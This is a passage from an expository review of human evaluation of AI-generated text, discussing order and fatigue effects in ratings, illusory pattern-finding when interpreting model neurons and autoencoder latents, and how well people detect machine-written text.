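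The reference also raised agreement in most conditions. When both questions were on one screen, the intraclass correlation for readability, a measure of agreement for numerical scores, rose from 0.74 to 0.92. On separate screens, it fell slightly for readability, from 0.87 to 0.84, but rose for coherence from 0.15 to 0.73. Santhanam and colleagues suspect that agreement can rise just because everyone stays near the same anchor. But workers could use any numbers they liked, so the reference may also have helped by giving them a common scale. The experiment can't separate these explanations, or the effect of the number from that of the text. Showing some workers the same reply with a score of 50 would help.

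Showing evaluators a suggested answer can be worth the risk that they anchor on its mistakes. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to review error marks made earlier by themselves, by someone else or by an automatic system. In one document per language pair, the researchers planted false marks on words that none of three earlier evaluators had faulted. Reviewers left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 24.8% in English–German ones. A few reviewers account for much of this. One English–German reviewer kept 78.8%, while the median reviewer kept 13.5%.

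Even so, reviewing improved the marks overall, mostly because reviewers found errors that the first pass had missed. Riley and colleagues compared groups that had no evaluators in common, so a shared set of suggestions could not explain the result. Agreement on which of two translations was better rose from 57% to as much as 66% for English–German when both groups' marks had been reviewed. A project that uses suggestions can plant a few false ones to identify reviewers who accept everything.

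### Practice and fatigue

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analyzed the labels that 908 people in the United States gave to 3,000 tweets. Each person marked hate speech and offensive language in a batch of 50 tweets. Fifteen people saw each batch, three in each of five versions of the form. Some versions asked for both labels on one screen, some used two screens per tweet, and some asked for one label on all 50 tweets before asking for the other.

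People were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive. The layout of the form made a larger difference. At the start of a batch, people marked about 28% of tweets as hateful when both labels were on one screen and 35% when they labeled hate speech in a separate second pass.

Beck and colleagues consider two causes. Earlier tweets might change how evaluators see later ones, through contrast or assimilation, or evaluators might get tired or bored and stop looking for offence. The researchers lean towards fatigue, but the evidence is mixed. In a second pass through the batch, when evaluators should be most tired, hate speech labels declined by about six points, while offensive language labels barely declined.

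The decline is also less certain than the published standard errors imply. All 15 people saw the tweets of a batch in the same order, so the later tweets may have happened to be somewhat milder. The published standard errors are calculated as if the 44,550 answers were independent. If the evaluators had agreed perfectly about every tweet, the correct standard errors would be nearly four times as large, and neither decline would be distinguishable from chance. Agreement was not perfect, so the correct standard errors are somewhere between the published ones and those larger ones.

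It is easier to show that evaluators speed up as they work than that their judgments get worse. Evaluators in *Error Span Annotation* became 0.17 to 0.20 seconds faster with every translated segment. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in the southern African language Setswana as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for unclear cases. The median gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Agreement also fell, from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

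But speed didn't predict disagreement. The students had spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. Abdulmumin and colleagues read this as a sign that the students were labelling without paying attention. That is possible, but labels drawn at random in the proportions of the finished dataset would form runs averaging about 1.6, and a batch with more neutral tweets than usual would lengthen the runs even if everyone was paying attention.

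The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share a similar state of mind. But students who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other may also have been in the same room and could have talked about it. The students worked close together in time mainly in the early batches, so anything else that changed over the project could also contribute to the gap.

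Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, found no evidence of fatigue among 73 crowd workers who wrote reading-comprehension questions. Signs of low effort, such as copying from the passage, hardly correlated with how many questions a worker had already written (between −0.09 and 0.02). However, workers could write only about 32 questions each, and writing a question is a different task from rating a text.

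### Direct tests on model outputs

The studies of tweets make sequence effects plausible for generated text but don't show how large they are. Direct evidence is scarce, and the most extensive data, from Mathur and colleagues, cover translations from 2013.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) describes the study closest to current preference collection. Each of 94 people scored pairs of chatbot responses in 20 conversations, either as text or as speech. People who read the responses took roughly 40% less time by the end, yet average scores showed no significant change in either group. The results don't rule out a drift of about three points on the 100-point scale. Evaluators' attention could also have dropped without changing the average, since a bored evaluator can give random scores around the same mean. Twenty conversations is a short session for someone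 who labels data for a living.

Longer projects have produced some reassuring evidence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) checked whether evaluators' standards shifted over months of comparing summaries. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one unchanging model, and the model's share of wins stayed roughly constant.

In multi-turn chat, the earlier text is part of what the evaluator is judging. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) found that workers' judgments of later chatbot turns predicted their final score for the whole conversation more strongly than their judgments of earlier turns did. Workers may have remembered the end best, but a late failure may also deserve more weight, for example if the bot contradicts everything it said before.

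None of these studies tests whether reading a good pair of chatbot responses changes an evaluator's choice in the next pair. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats changes in an evaluator's state during preference labelling as a possible effect for developers to audit, not an established one.

### One order for everyone

Crowdsourcing projects often shuffle a batch once and then give every evaluator the same order, so any sequence effect becomes an error they all share. If a mediocre translation comes right after a terrible one, everybody's score for it shifts the same way.

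The shared shift also makes evaluators look more reliable. Suppose that real differences in quality add 1 to the variance of the scores, sequence effects add 0.25 and personal noise adds 1. If each evaluator reads the texts in a separate random order, the sequence effects differ between people, and two people's scores correlate at 1 / 2.25 = 0.44. If they share one order, the correlation rises to 1.25 / 2.25 = 0.56, although neither person has become more accurate. The average score of a very large group would correlate perfectly with quality if the orders were separate, but at no more than 0.89 if the order were shared.

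Mathur and colleagues' workers saw the translations in the same order, and averaging their scores did not remove the error. With one worker per sentence, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. With 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since the sentences that happened to follow good ones may have been slightly better. But the β₁ of 0.030 probably understates the effect, because the average score used to measure quality already included the shared shift.

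Mathur and colleagues don't expect this effect to change the ranking of translation systems, because each system's outputs appeared in random places across many sentences. But the scores of individual sentences are still wrong, which matters to anyone who trains an automatic metric on them. Someone could also cheat by always placing a system's output after good translations, which would raise its scores in this setting.

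### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy, which Mathur and colleagues recommend, is to shuffle the items separately for each evaluator. This turns the sequence effects into independent noise that averaging can reduce, although much of the noise will remain with only three evaluators per item.

Balanced orders do better than chance with small numbers. In a Williams square, each item appears equally often in every position and follows every other item equally often. For responses from four models, it takes four orders:

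| Evaluator | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Model B's response comes directly after A's, C's and D's once each. With 30 items, the design needs 30 orders, and it balances only which item comes immediately before each one. That would have been enough for Gemini in Li and Ding's experiment, but Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions also depended on the items two and three places back.

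Shuffling can also remove context that evaluators need. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, had people rate the emotion in clips from spoken monologues. Listeners who heard the clips in their original order gave ratings closer to the speakers' own than listeners who heard them shuffled, but agreed less with one another. Researchers evaluating chatbot conversations should therefore shuffle the conversations but keep the turns within each one in order.

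Calibration items can prepare evaluators for the task or monitor them during it. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants practised on five questions with example answers for every point of the scale, and had to reach 80% agreement with experts before they could start. Some practice probably helps, because the previous score influenced the next one most strongly early in Mathur and colleagues' batches. However, the examples can become anchors shared by all the evaluators. Control items that recur throughout a project, like the summaries from the unchanging model, reveal a shift in standards only if the shift affects those items.

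The same project limited participants to 60 ratings per session and told them to take breaks. This is sensible, but nobody has shown that 60 is the right number. Breaks may also make ratings less consistent if evaluators return with a slightly different standard, which is one possible explanation for the low agreement on Setswana tweets that the students labelled days apart.

Finally, researchers can correct for the sequence in the analysis by including the previous score, as in Mathur and colleagues' equation. They need a record of the order in which each person saw the items, and if everyone saw the same order, they can't fully separate an item's quality from the effect of the item before it. A single term for the previous score can also come out near zero when an evaluator both contrasts texts and keeps scores close together, because these offset each other. Adding a separate term for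 the previous text's quality, estimated from the scores of other people who saw the texts in other orders, would help to distinguish the two effects.

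## Finding patterns in random text

Some evaluators describe what a group of texts has in common instead of scoring or comparing them. Someone might read ten replies from a new chatbot and conclude that it likes to open with a compliment, or read ten sentences that activate one neuron and conclude that the neuron responds to cooking. Sometimes the texts share nothing, but evaluators say so less often than they should. Seeing a meaningful pattern in random or unrelated material is called apophenia. *Graphical inference for infovis*, by Wickham, Cook and colleagues, treats it as a risk for people who explore data by looking at charts, and people looking for a theme in texts face the same risk.

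### How often chance produces a pattern

Suppose that a chatbot opens one reply in ten with a compliment. The chance that a random set of ten replies contains three or more such openings is

1 − 0.9^10 − (10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9) − (45 × 0.1² × 0.9^8) = 0.07

A reader who looks only for compliments will therefore find at least three of them in 7% of sets. But a reader open to any pattern will also notice rhetorical questions, mentions of food, numbered lists and many other properties. With 20 such properties, each present in a tenth of replies and independent of the others, the chance that at least one appears three or more times in a set is 1 − 0.93^20, or about 77%.

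The figure depends on how common the properties are and on how many texts must share one before it counts as a pattern:

| Share of texts with each property | One given property in 3+ of 10 texts | Any of 20 properties in 3+ of 10 | Any of 20 properties in 5+ of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7% | 77% | 3% |
| 20% | 32% | almost 100% | 49% |

Requiring five texts to share a property, instead of three, removes most coincidences involving rare properties but leaves many involving common ones. Real properties also overlap. A set with several battles in it will probably have several dates too, so 20 properties offer fewer than 20 independent chances of a coincidence. But readers can notice more than 20 properties, including topic, tense, tone, length and punctuation, and they don't have to decide in advance which ones will count.

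This freedom makes an ordinary significance test misleading. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) warns against discovering a feature and then "confirming" it on the same data with a test designed for that feature. A reader who notices three compliments and then calculates the probability of three compliments will get 7%, but the relevant figure is the 77% chance of noticing something.

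### Ten sentences at a time

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) measured how often people find patterns in random sentences. They had originally set out to learn what individual neurons respond to in BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT converts each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, one for each neuron. The researchers sorted the sentences of a corpus by a neuron's number and read the ten with the highest values.

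The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly followed different patterns in three corpora. On the website Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs, so anyone who used only that corpus would have concluded that the neuron detects questions about lyrics. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and reported historical events, such as a German air raid in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora.

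To find out how much the readers themselves contributed, the researchers mixed three kinds of sets: the top ten sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, the top ten for each of 33 random directions (combinations of all 768 neurons with random weights), and 29 sets of ten sentences drawn at random. The last 29 sets were null items, controls in which there should be nothing to find.

Two people read each set. They knew which corpus it came from but not which of the three kinds it was. A pattern could be in meaning, wording or form (such as similar length), but at least three sentences had to share it.

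| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both evaluators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) | 6.80 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 5.05 |

At least one evaluator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences (52%). Evaluators reported a pattern in 19 of the 58 individual readings (33%).

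The two evaluators also agreed little about which random sets had a pattern. Their answers matched on 62% of these sets, which is only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of about 0.14). Both found a pattern in four of the sets, but even this may overstate their agreement, because the researchers did not require the patterns to be the same.

The six evaluators differed in how readily they saw patterns, with averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set. One person reported 40 patterns in 25 sets and another 23 patterns in 40. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute some of this variation to overactive imagination. Some could also be due to differences between the sets, since the evaluators didn't all read the same ones.

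The experiment is small, so the 95% interval around the 52% is wide, from about 34% to 69%. The rate may also differ a good deal between corpora. At least one evaluator found a pattern in 12 of the 18 random sets from the two Wikipedia-based corpora, but neither did in any of the five from Quora. The researchers were their own evaluators and knew that some of the sets were random, which may have made them more cautious than people who expect every set to have a pattern. The rate could therefore be higher among ordinary evaluators, but it can't be determined from these data.

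### Coincidence, corpus and wrong cause

It would be a mistake to read the 82% for random directions as the rate at which people imagine things. Evaluators reported patterns in these sets far more often than in random sentences from the same corpora, so most of the patterns must have been there. A simple correction gives a rough estimate:

share of sets with a real pattern = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

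Both evaluators reported a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions. If both always notice a real pattern, and both report one in 14% of sets that have none, then about 79% of the sets from random directions contained a real pattern, since (0.82 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.79. The same calculation gives 77% for neurons.

This happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so they lie near one another in a space of 768 dimensions. The sentences furthest out in any one direction are often neighbours, and therefore tend to resemble one another. In the same way, the ten most north-easterly houses in a city are probably in the same district and look alike, but that doesn't mean the direction north-east represents a style of house. Sentences from the four corpora also occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction come from a different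 neighbourhood in each corpus.

A few unusual sentences add to the illusion. The most isolated 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question, about a word in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most isolated 10% of sentences.

An evaluator who reports a pattern can therefore be wrong in several ways. One is to mistake a coincidence for a pattern, as when three of ten random sentences happen to mention animals. The evaluator has counted correctly, but the process that generated the sentences doesn't favor animals, so the next ten will probably mention fewer.

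A pattern may also reflect something common in the corpus. Ten random sentences from novels will often include several lines of quoted speech because novels contain so much of it. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that topics common in the corpora explain some of the patterns in random sets. The average of five sentences per pattern also suggests this, since a property found in a tenth of sentences usually reaches only three or four when it passes the threshold by luck. Evaluators may also have stretched their categories to fit more sentences.

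Finally, a pattern can be real and unusual for the corpus but have a different cause than the evaluator thinks. Quora users' questions about songs resemble one another and activate neuron 221 strongly, but it is a mistake to infer that neuron 221 detects questions about songs. People trying to recognize machine-written text can make a similar mistake when they treat a real feature of a text as a sign of its author. Most of the 82% for random directions comes from the corpora and from patterns attributed to the wrong cause, and less of it comes from coincidence.

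BERT's neurons do carry information, but reading ten sentences with extreme activations is a poor way to find it. For example, the word "quick" becomes steadily less frequent in Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 rises. The researchers divided sentences into five groups by activation and checked, for many pairs of neurons and words, whether the word's frequency changed steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, it did for 23% to 30% of pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, it did so in all four corpora.

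### Meaning in meaningless material

People also find meaning in single sentences that have none. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked people how profound they found grammatical sentences made of randomly arranged buzzwords. The researchers concluded that a general readiness to accept statements as true may be an important part of finding such sentences profound.

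A high rating for nonsense is hard to interpret by itself, because some people rate everything generously. Suppose two evaluators each give random sentences an average of 3 out of 5 for profundity. If one gives thoughtful sentences 3.1 and the other gives them 4.5, only the second can tell thoughtful sentences from random ones. An experiment therefore needs both meaningful and meaningless items, and the gap between their ratings is more informative than either rating alone.

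Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested people and language models in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, but their evidence is weaker than the title suggests. They define illusory pattern perception as seeing a coherent and meaningful relationship where the evidence is random, unrelated or insufficient. They measure it as the strength of the relationship a person perceives minus the strength the evidence supports. About 100 people did each of three tasks.

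In one task, people read 26 statements about the members of one animal community and 13 about another. The same share of statements described good behaviour in both, 18 of 26 and 9 of 13. Of the participants, 46% then chose a teammate from the smaller community, which is not significantly below half.

Another task used companies instead of communities. There were 24 reports about the larger company and 12 about the smaller, and two-thirds of each set were positive. Only 40% of people invested in the smaller company. Mai and colleagues count this as an illusion because the proportions were equal. The result is significant in their one-sided test, but with 100 people a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

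Preferring the larger company may be reasonable rather than the result of an illusion. Someone who starts out treating every possible share of good news as equally likely should estimate the share as (16 + 1) / (24 + 2) = 65.4% for the larger company and (8 + 1) / (12 + 2) = 64.3% for the smaller one. The larger company's estimate is also less uncertain because its record is longer, which is a good reason for a cautious investor to choose that company.

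The third task described pairs of events that might be connected, such as a surge of emails and a decision about a promotion. People rated the connection from 1 to 7, with 4 labelled "uncertain", and gave an average of 4.34. This is clearly but only slightly above 4, and suggestive timing is some evidence of a connection, even if weak. Most of the nine language models in the study strayed further from the neutral answers than people did.

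None of these tasks used purely random material, so they provide little evidence about apophenia in the strict sense. The task using Bolukbasi and colleagues' random sets is closer to what evaluators of generated text do.

### The word that doesn't belong

Asking evaluators a question that has a correct answer, instead of "What do these have in common?", can make them rely less on their imagination. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) did this for topic models, which are statistical methods that sort the vocabulary of a collection of documents into themes. Researchers had usually judged a theme by looking at its most probable words and deciding that they made sense.

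Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another. Eight crowd workers tried to pick out the intruder. Most people will find "apple" in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they have to guess in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", and a guess is right one time in six. If all eight workers guess, at least half will pick the intruder in about 3% of sets.

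An evaluator may be able to invent a theme for any list of words, but an invented theme doesn't help to find the intruder. A model can therefore fail this test, and models sometimes did so even when the usual statistics gave good results. One type of model generally predicted unseen text best but did worst with human evaluators.

The test measures the quality of the topic, so a "wrong" answer isn't necessarily the evaluator's mistake. One topic from *New York Times* articles consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis", although the model had put it in the topic and the planted intruder was a different word. They had correctly noticed a political theme that the topic only partly followed. Their wrong answers therefore show that the topic was muddled.

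The test also depends on vocabulary. Someone who has never seen the word "basidia" may pick it as the intruder from a list of terms about fungi. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, therefore asked participants whether they knew most of the words. They also reviewed 40 papers on newer topic models and found that none had systematically tested its topics on people. The papers relied on automatic scores of how often a topic's words occur together. In a new comparison of three models, some models scored higher than others on these measures where human evaluators found no clear difference.

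### Null items and the Rorschach protocol

For open questions, the most direct control is to mix in null items and count how often evaluators still report a pattern. Buja and colleagues proposed a formal version for statistical charts and named it the Rorschach protocol, after the inkblot test. An analyst looks at a series of charts made from data with no structure, and the analyst's false-alarm rate is the share of charts in which they report a discovery. The analyst may report any feature, so the rate covers every pattern they are inclined to see, including patterns nobody thought to list.

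The researcher creates null data by shuffling the real data to remove the relationship being tested while keeping everything else the same. For a chart of house prices against climate, Buja and colleagues randomly shuffle the prices among the cities. For text, the researcher can randomly assign sentences from the same corpus to sets. If the real sets contain ten sentences of about 20 words, the null sets should too, or evaluators could recognize them by their length.

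Analysts shouldn't know that every chart shows only noise, because they may then stop looking. Buja and colleagues suggest including the real chart with a known probability, so that analysts always have a chance of seeing it. The person running the test shouldn't have seen the real chart, so that they don't give hints.

Measuring one person's false-alarm rate takes more null items than most projects include. If the true rate is near 30%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 80 null items. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment, six people made 58 readings of random sets, or about ten each. That is enough to show that the group found patterns in random text, but too few to identify which members did so most often.

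Hiding the condition from evaluators is a separate safeguard that prevents them from seeing more patterns in the sets that are supposed to have them. It doesn't make them less inclined to see patterns overall. In the BERT experiment, the evaluators couldn't favour the sets that came from neurons, but knowing the corpus may have suggested some answers. For example, a reader who knows that ten sentences come from Wikipedia can think of "military history" as a possible pattern before reading any of them.

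### A lineup of twenty sets

Null items measure how often an evaluator is wrong in general. To test one particular pattern, Buja and colleagues use a lineup, named after the police procedure. The viewer sees 20 charts, 19 null and one showing the real data, and picks the chart that differs most from the rest.

Applied to text, a lineup could test whether the top ten sentences for a neuron have more in common than ten random sentences from the same corpus. The researcher would:

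1. draw 19 sets of ten sentences at random
2. insert the real set at a random place among them
3. ask an evaluator who has never seen the real set which of the 20 has the clearest common theme

If the real set is no different from a random draw, the evaluator is equally likely to pick any of the 20 sets, so the chance of picking the real one is 1/20, or 0.05. A correct choice is therefore evidence of a real pattern at the conventional 5% level, even if the evaluator doesn't name the theme. It doesn't matter how many properties the evaluator considered or how readily they imagine patterns, because they examined the 19 decoys in the same way.

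A lineup takes a lot of reading, in this case 200 sentences for one result. Shorter lineups are easier but give weaker evidence. Wickham and colleagues show readers six maps, one of real cancer deaths and five simulated, so a reader has a one-in-six chance of finding the real map by luck. An evaluator can do each lineup only once, because they may recognize the real set the next time.

Several evaluators can strengthen the result. If K people each face 20 sets and choose independently, the probability that k or more of them pick the real one by chance is the upper tail of a binomial distribution with K trials and a success rate of 0.05. For at least three of five people, that probability is about 0.001. (Buja and colleagues' article prints the inequality the wrong way round, as its own example shows.)

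Like a majority vote, this calculation depends on independence. If five people have exactly the same sense of what makes a theme clear and see the same lineup, they will all pick the same set, and the chance that it is the real one remains 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 3.2 million. If each person gets fresh decoys, the real set must have a clearer theme than 95 different decoys for all five to pick it. The chance of that is 1 in 96, still far from the figure for independent choices. Real people partly share their tastes, so the chance for a real group will be somewhere in between.

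Testing many patterns makes it more likely that some will pass by chance. Among 25 neurons that respond to nothing in particular, we would expect one or two to pass a lineup at the 5% level. A researcher who reports only the neurons that passed will be reporting false discoveries that look convincing.

The choice of decoys also determines what a lineup tests. If the decoys are random sentences, evaluators will often pick out the real set because BERT groups similar sentences together, but they would pick out the top sentences for a random direction just as often. To support the claim that a neuron is special, a lineup should use the top sentences for 19 random directions as decoys. The real set would then be much harder to pick out, since both evaluators found patterns in 82% of such sets.

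### Predictions about new texts

Another control is to have the evaluator settle on a description of a pattern, then test it on texts they didn't use to form it. A coincidental pattern will usually disappear. For example, if three of ten replies open with a compliment but the chatbot does so in only one reply in ten overall, the next ten replies will contain one such opening on average.

Predictions are also easier to score than descriptions, which can be as fluent and unfounded as the reasons Wu's participants gave. In *C²R*, evaluators predicted whether each of 15 further documents activated the neuron. If half of the documents did, someone who guessed would get 12 or more right only about 2% of the time.

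Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, used the same approach to test topic models. At least four crowd workers read seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic and wrote a label for it. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each of seven new documents fitted their label. One of the seven was a null item, a document the model scored as almost unrelated to the topic. A later ranking step also included an Amazon review of kitchen sponges, to catch workers who weren't paying attention.

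This design lets evaluators use different words. For one topic in a collection of bills from the US Congress, one person wrote "Individual Protection Laws" and another "Labor Laws and Protections". The labels are similar, but a bill about consumer privacy would fit the first much better than the second. Comparing ratings of new documents shows whether such a difference matters in practice.

Krippendorff's alpha between evaluators' ratings was only 0.31 to 0.37 for the congressional bills, depending on the model, and 0.55 to 0.71 for Wikipedia articles. It rose to 0.80 for groups of articles based on Wikipedia's own categories, which the researchers knew had a common theme. These groups are the counterpart of null items and show that people can do the task when there is something to find, so the low agreement on the bills probably comes from the topics or the material, not the instructions.

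When researchers test a prediction on new texts, the mistakes they can find depend on where those texts come from. Testing on new Quora questions would show whether the link between neuron 221 and song lyrics was a coincidence, and the link would probably hold. Researchers would need texts from other sources, such as Wikipedia or novels, to discover that the pattern is specific to Quora.

### Random networks as a baseline

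Even a description that makes accurate predictions can credit a pattern to the wrong cause. This problem shows up clearly in descriptions of a network's parts, which researchers now mostly use language models to write and test. These descriptions are usually of the units, or latents, of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity of the language model being studied using many thousands of units, only a few of which are active at once. A language model describes what activates a latent, then the same model or another one uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. A high score for these predictions is supposed to indicate that the latent represents something the studied model has learned.

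Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models and scored the interpretability of 100 latents from each autoencoder. In many settings the scores were similar to those for the original trained models, especially for the larger ones.

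The descriptions of random networks referred to real patterns. A network with random weights still reacts differently to different words, so a latent can reliably respond to a single word, and "activates on this word" is an accurate description. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model new random noise in place of each occurrence of a word, the scores fell to near chance. The scores therefore distinguished structure from noise, but they didn't show whether the network had learned that structure or it was already in the text.

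Heap and colleagues found that latents from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while latents from random networks mostly responded to only one or a few words. The average score doesn't measure this difference, and they don't conclude that trained networks contain nothing more than random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. Each latent has a direction in the space of the model's activity, and in one version these directions had to stay close to their random starting points. Descriptions of that version's latents predicted their activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ordinary autoencoder and 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude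 that a high score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

But a direction counted as "close" to its starting point if it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in this model's space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the restricted autoencoder could still learn a lot. A stricter version set the weights that determine what activates each latent at random and kept them fixed, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 70%.

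## Guessing whether a person or a machine wrote a text

Researchers who ask evaluators to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text know the right answer, because they either collected the text from a person or generated it themselves, whereas they often can't look up the right answer when evaluators describe what a set of texts has in common. This makes guessing a good test of evaluators' reasons as well as their verdicts. If an evaluator says a person wrote a story because no machine would make a pirate miss his family, researchers can check who wrote it and whether stories that mention families come from people more often than other stories do.

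### Chance-level guesses about GPT-3

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had 780 crowd workers judge whether people or machines had written short passages. Each worker read five passages of a little over 100 words, either all stories beginning "Once upon a time", all local news or all recipes, and rated each one on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The machine texts came from GPT-2 for half of the workers and from its larger successor, GPT-3, for the other half. Each model had three human-written examples to imitate.

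Workers correctly identified 57.9% of the passages in the GPT-2 group and 49.9% in the GPT-3 group. Random guessing would get 50% right. The GPT-3 group recognized about 64% of the human texts but only 36% of the machine texts, because they answered "human" most of the time. They also answered "definitely" about half of the time.

Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 150 of the GPT-3 group's answers. Nearly half were about form, such as spelling or style, and a quarter were about content. The rest were beliefs about what machines can do, such as that AI usually has "terrible grammer". Some workers took formality, spelling mistakes and clarity as signs of a person, while others took them as signs of a machine. Agreement was therefore close to zero, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.00 and 0.05.

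### Cues people used and cues that worked

An evaluator can score 50% by guessing at random or by consistently following a useless cue. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found evidence that some people follow such cues. In their main experiments, 4,000 people judged whether a person or a machine had written the profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelancers and users of a dating site. Half of the profiles were generated by versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on real profiles. People were right 50% to 52% of the time, but they agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.07), so some of them must have relied on the same misleading cues.

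To identify these cues, the researchers calculated how each feature of a profile changed the odds that people would suspect a machine, and the odds that a machine had really written it. Values above 1 point to a machine:

| Feature | Odds ratio for people's suspicion | Odds ratio for the true source |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
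| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| Words about family | 0.91 | 1.01 (no clear link) |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (no clear link) |

People were right to suspect repetitive profiles, but gave repetition much less weight than it deserved. They took grammatical problems, rare word pairs, long words and contractions as signs of the wrong source. They were also more likely to think a person had written a profile if it mentioned family, although machine-written profiles mentioned family about as often.

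Readers could see some of the signs that a machine had written a profile. Other crowd workers marked profiles that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, without guessing who had written them. The researchers then called a profile machine-written if at least one in three of these workers had marked it, and were right 58.8% of the time. Combining the answers of two or three workers per profile explains little of the gain, since a majority of three people who vote independently and are each right 51.7% of the time would be right only 52.5% of the time. People apparently made better use of what they noticed when asked about a specific fault.

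Jakesch and colleagues selected machine-written profiles that their statistical models predicted people would trust. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

### Five readers who could tell

Some people are far better at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, took articles from American newspapers and magazines and had language models write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Of the first five people they hired, one, who edited machine-written text daily, labelled a batch of 60 articles almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did similarly well. These five frequent users then judged 300 articles, half of them machine-written, with no training or feedback, and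 their majority vote was wrong about one article.

The other four people from the first batch either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. They detected 57% of the machine-written articles, but they also flagged about 52% of the human ones. Their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, not much below the frequent users' 4.4.

The frequent users read whole articles and were paid enough to spend several minutes on each. Participants in the profile experiments spent a median of 14 seconds on 30 to 90 words. Having more text and more time probably helped the frequent users, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the four people who weren't frequent users read the same articles for the same pay.

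Russell and colleagues made the machine texts harder to recognize as the study went on. They had GPT-4o paraphrase its own articles, switched to OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro, and finally told o1-pro to avoid a list of giveaways that the five readers had supplied. The averages below come from the five readers' individual results:

| Source of the machine-written articles | Machine articles detected | Human articles wrongly flagged | Errors by majority vote |
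|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 0 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 0 of 60 |
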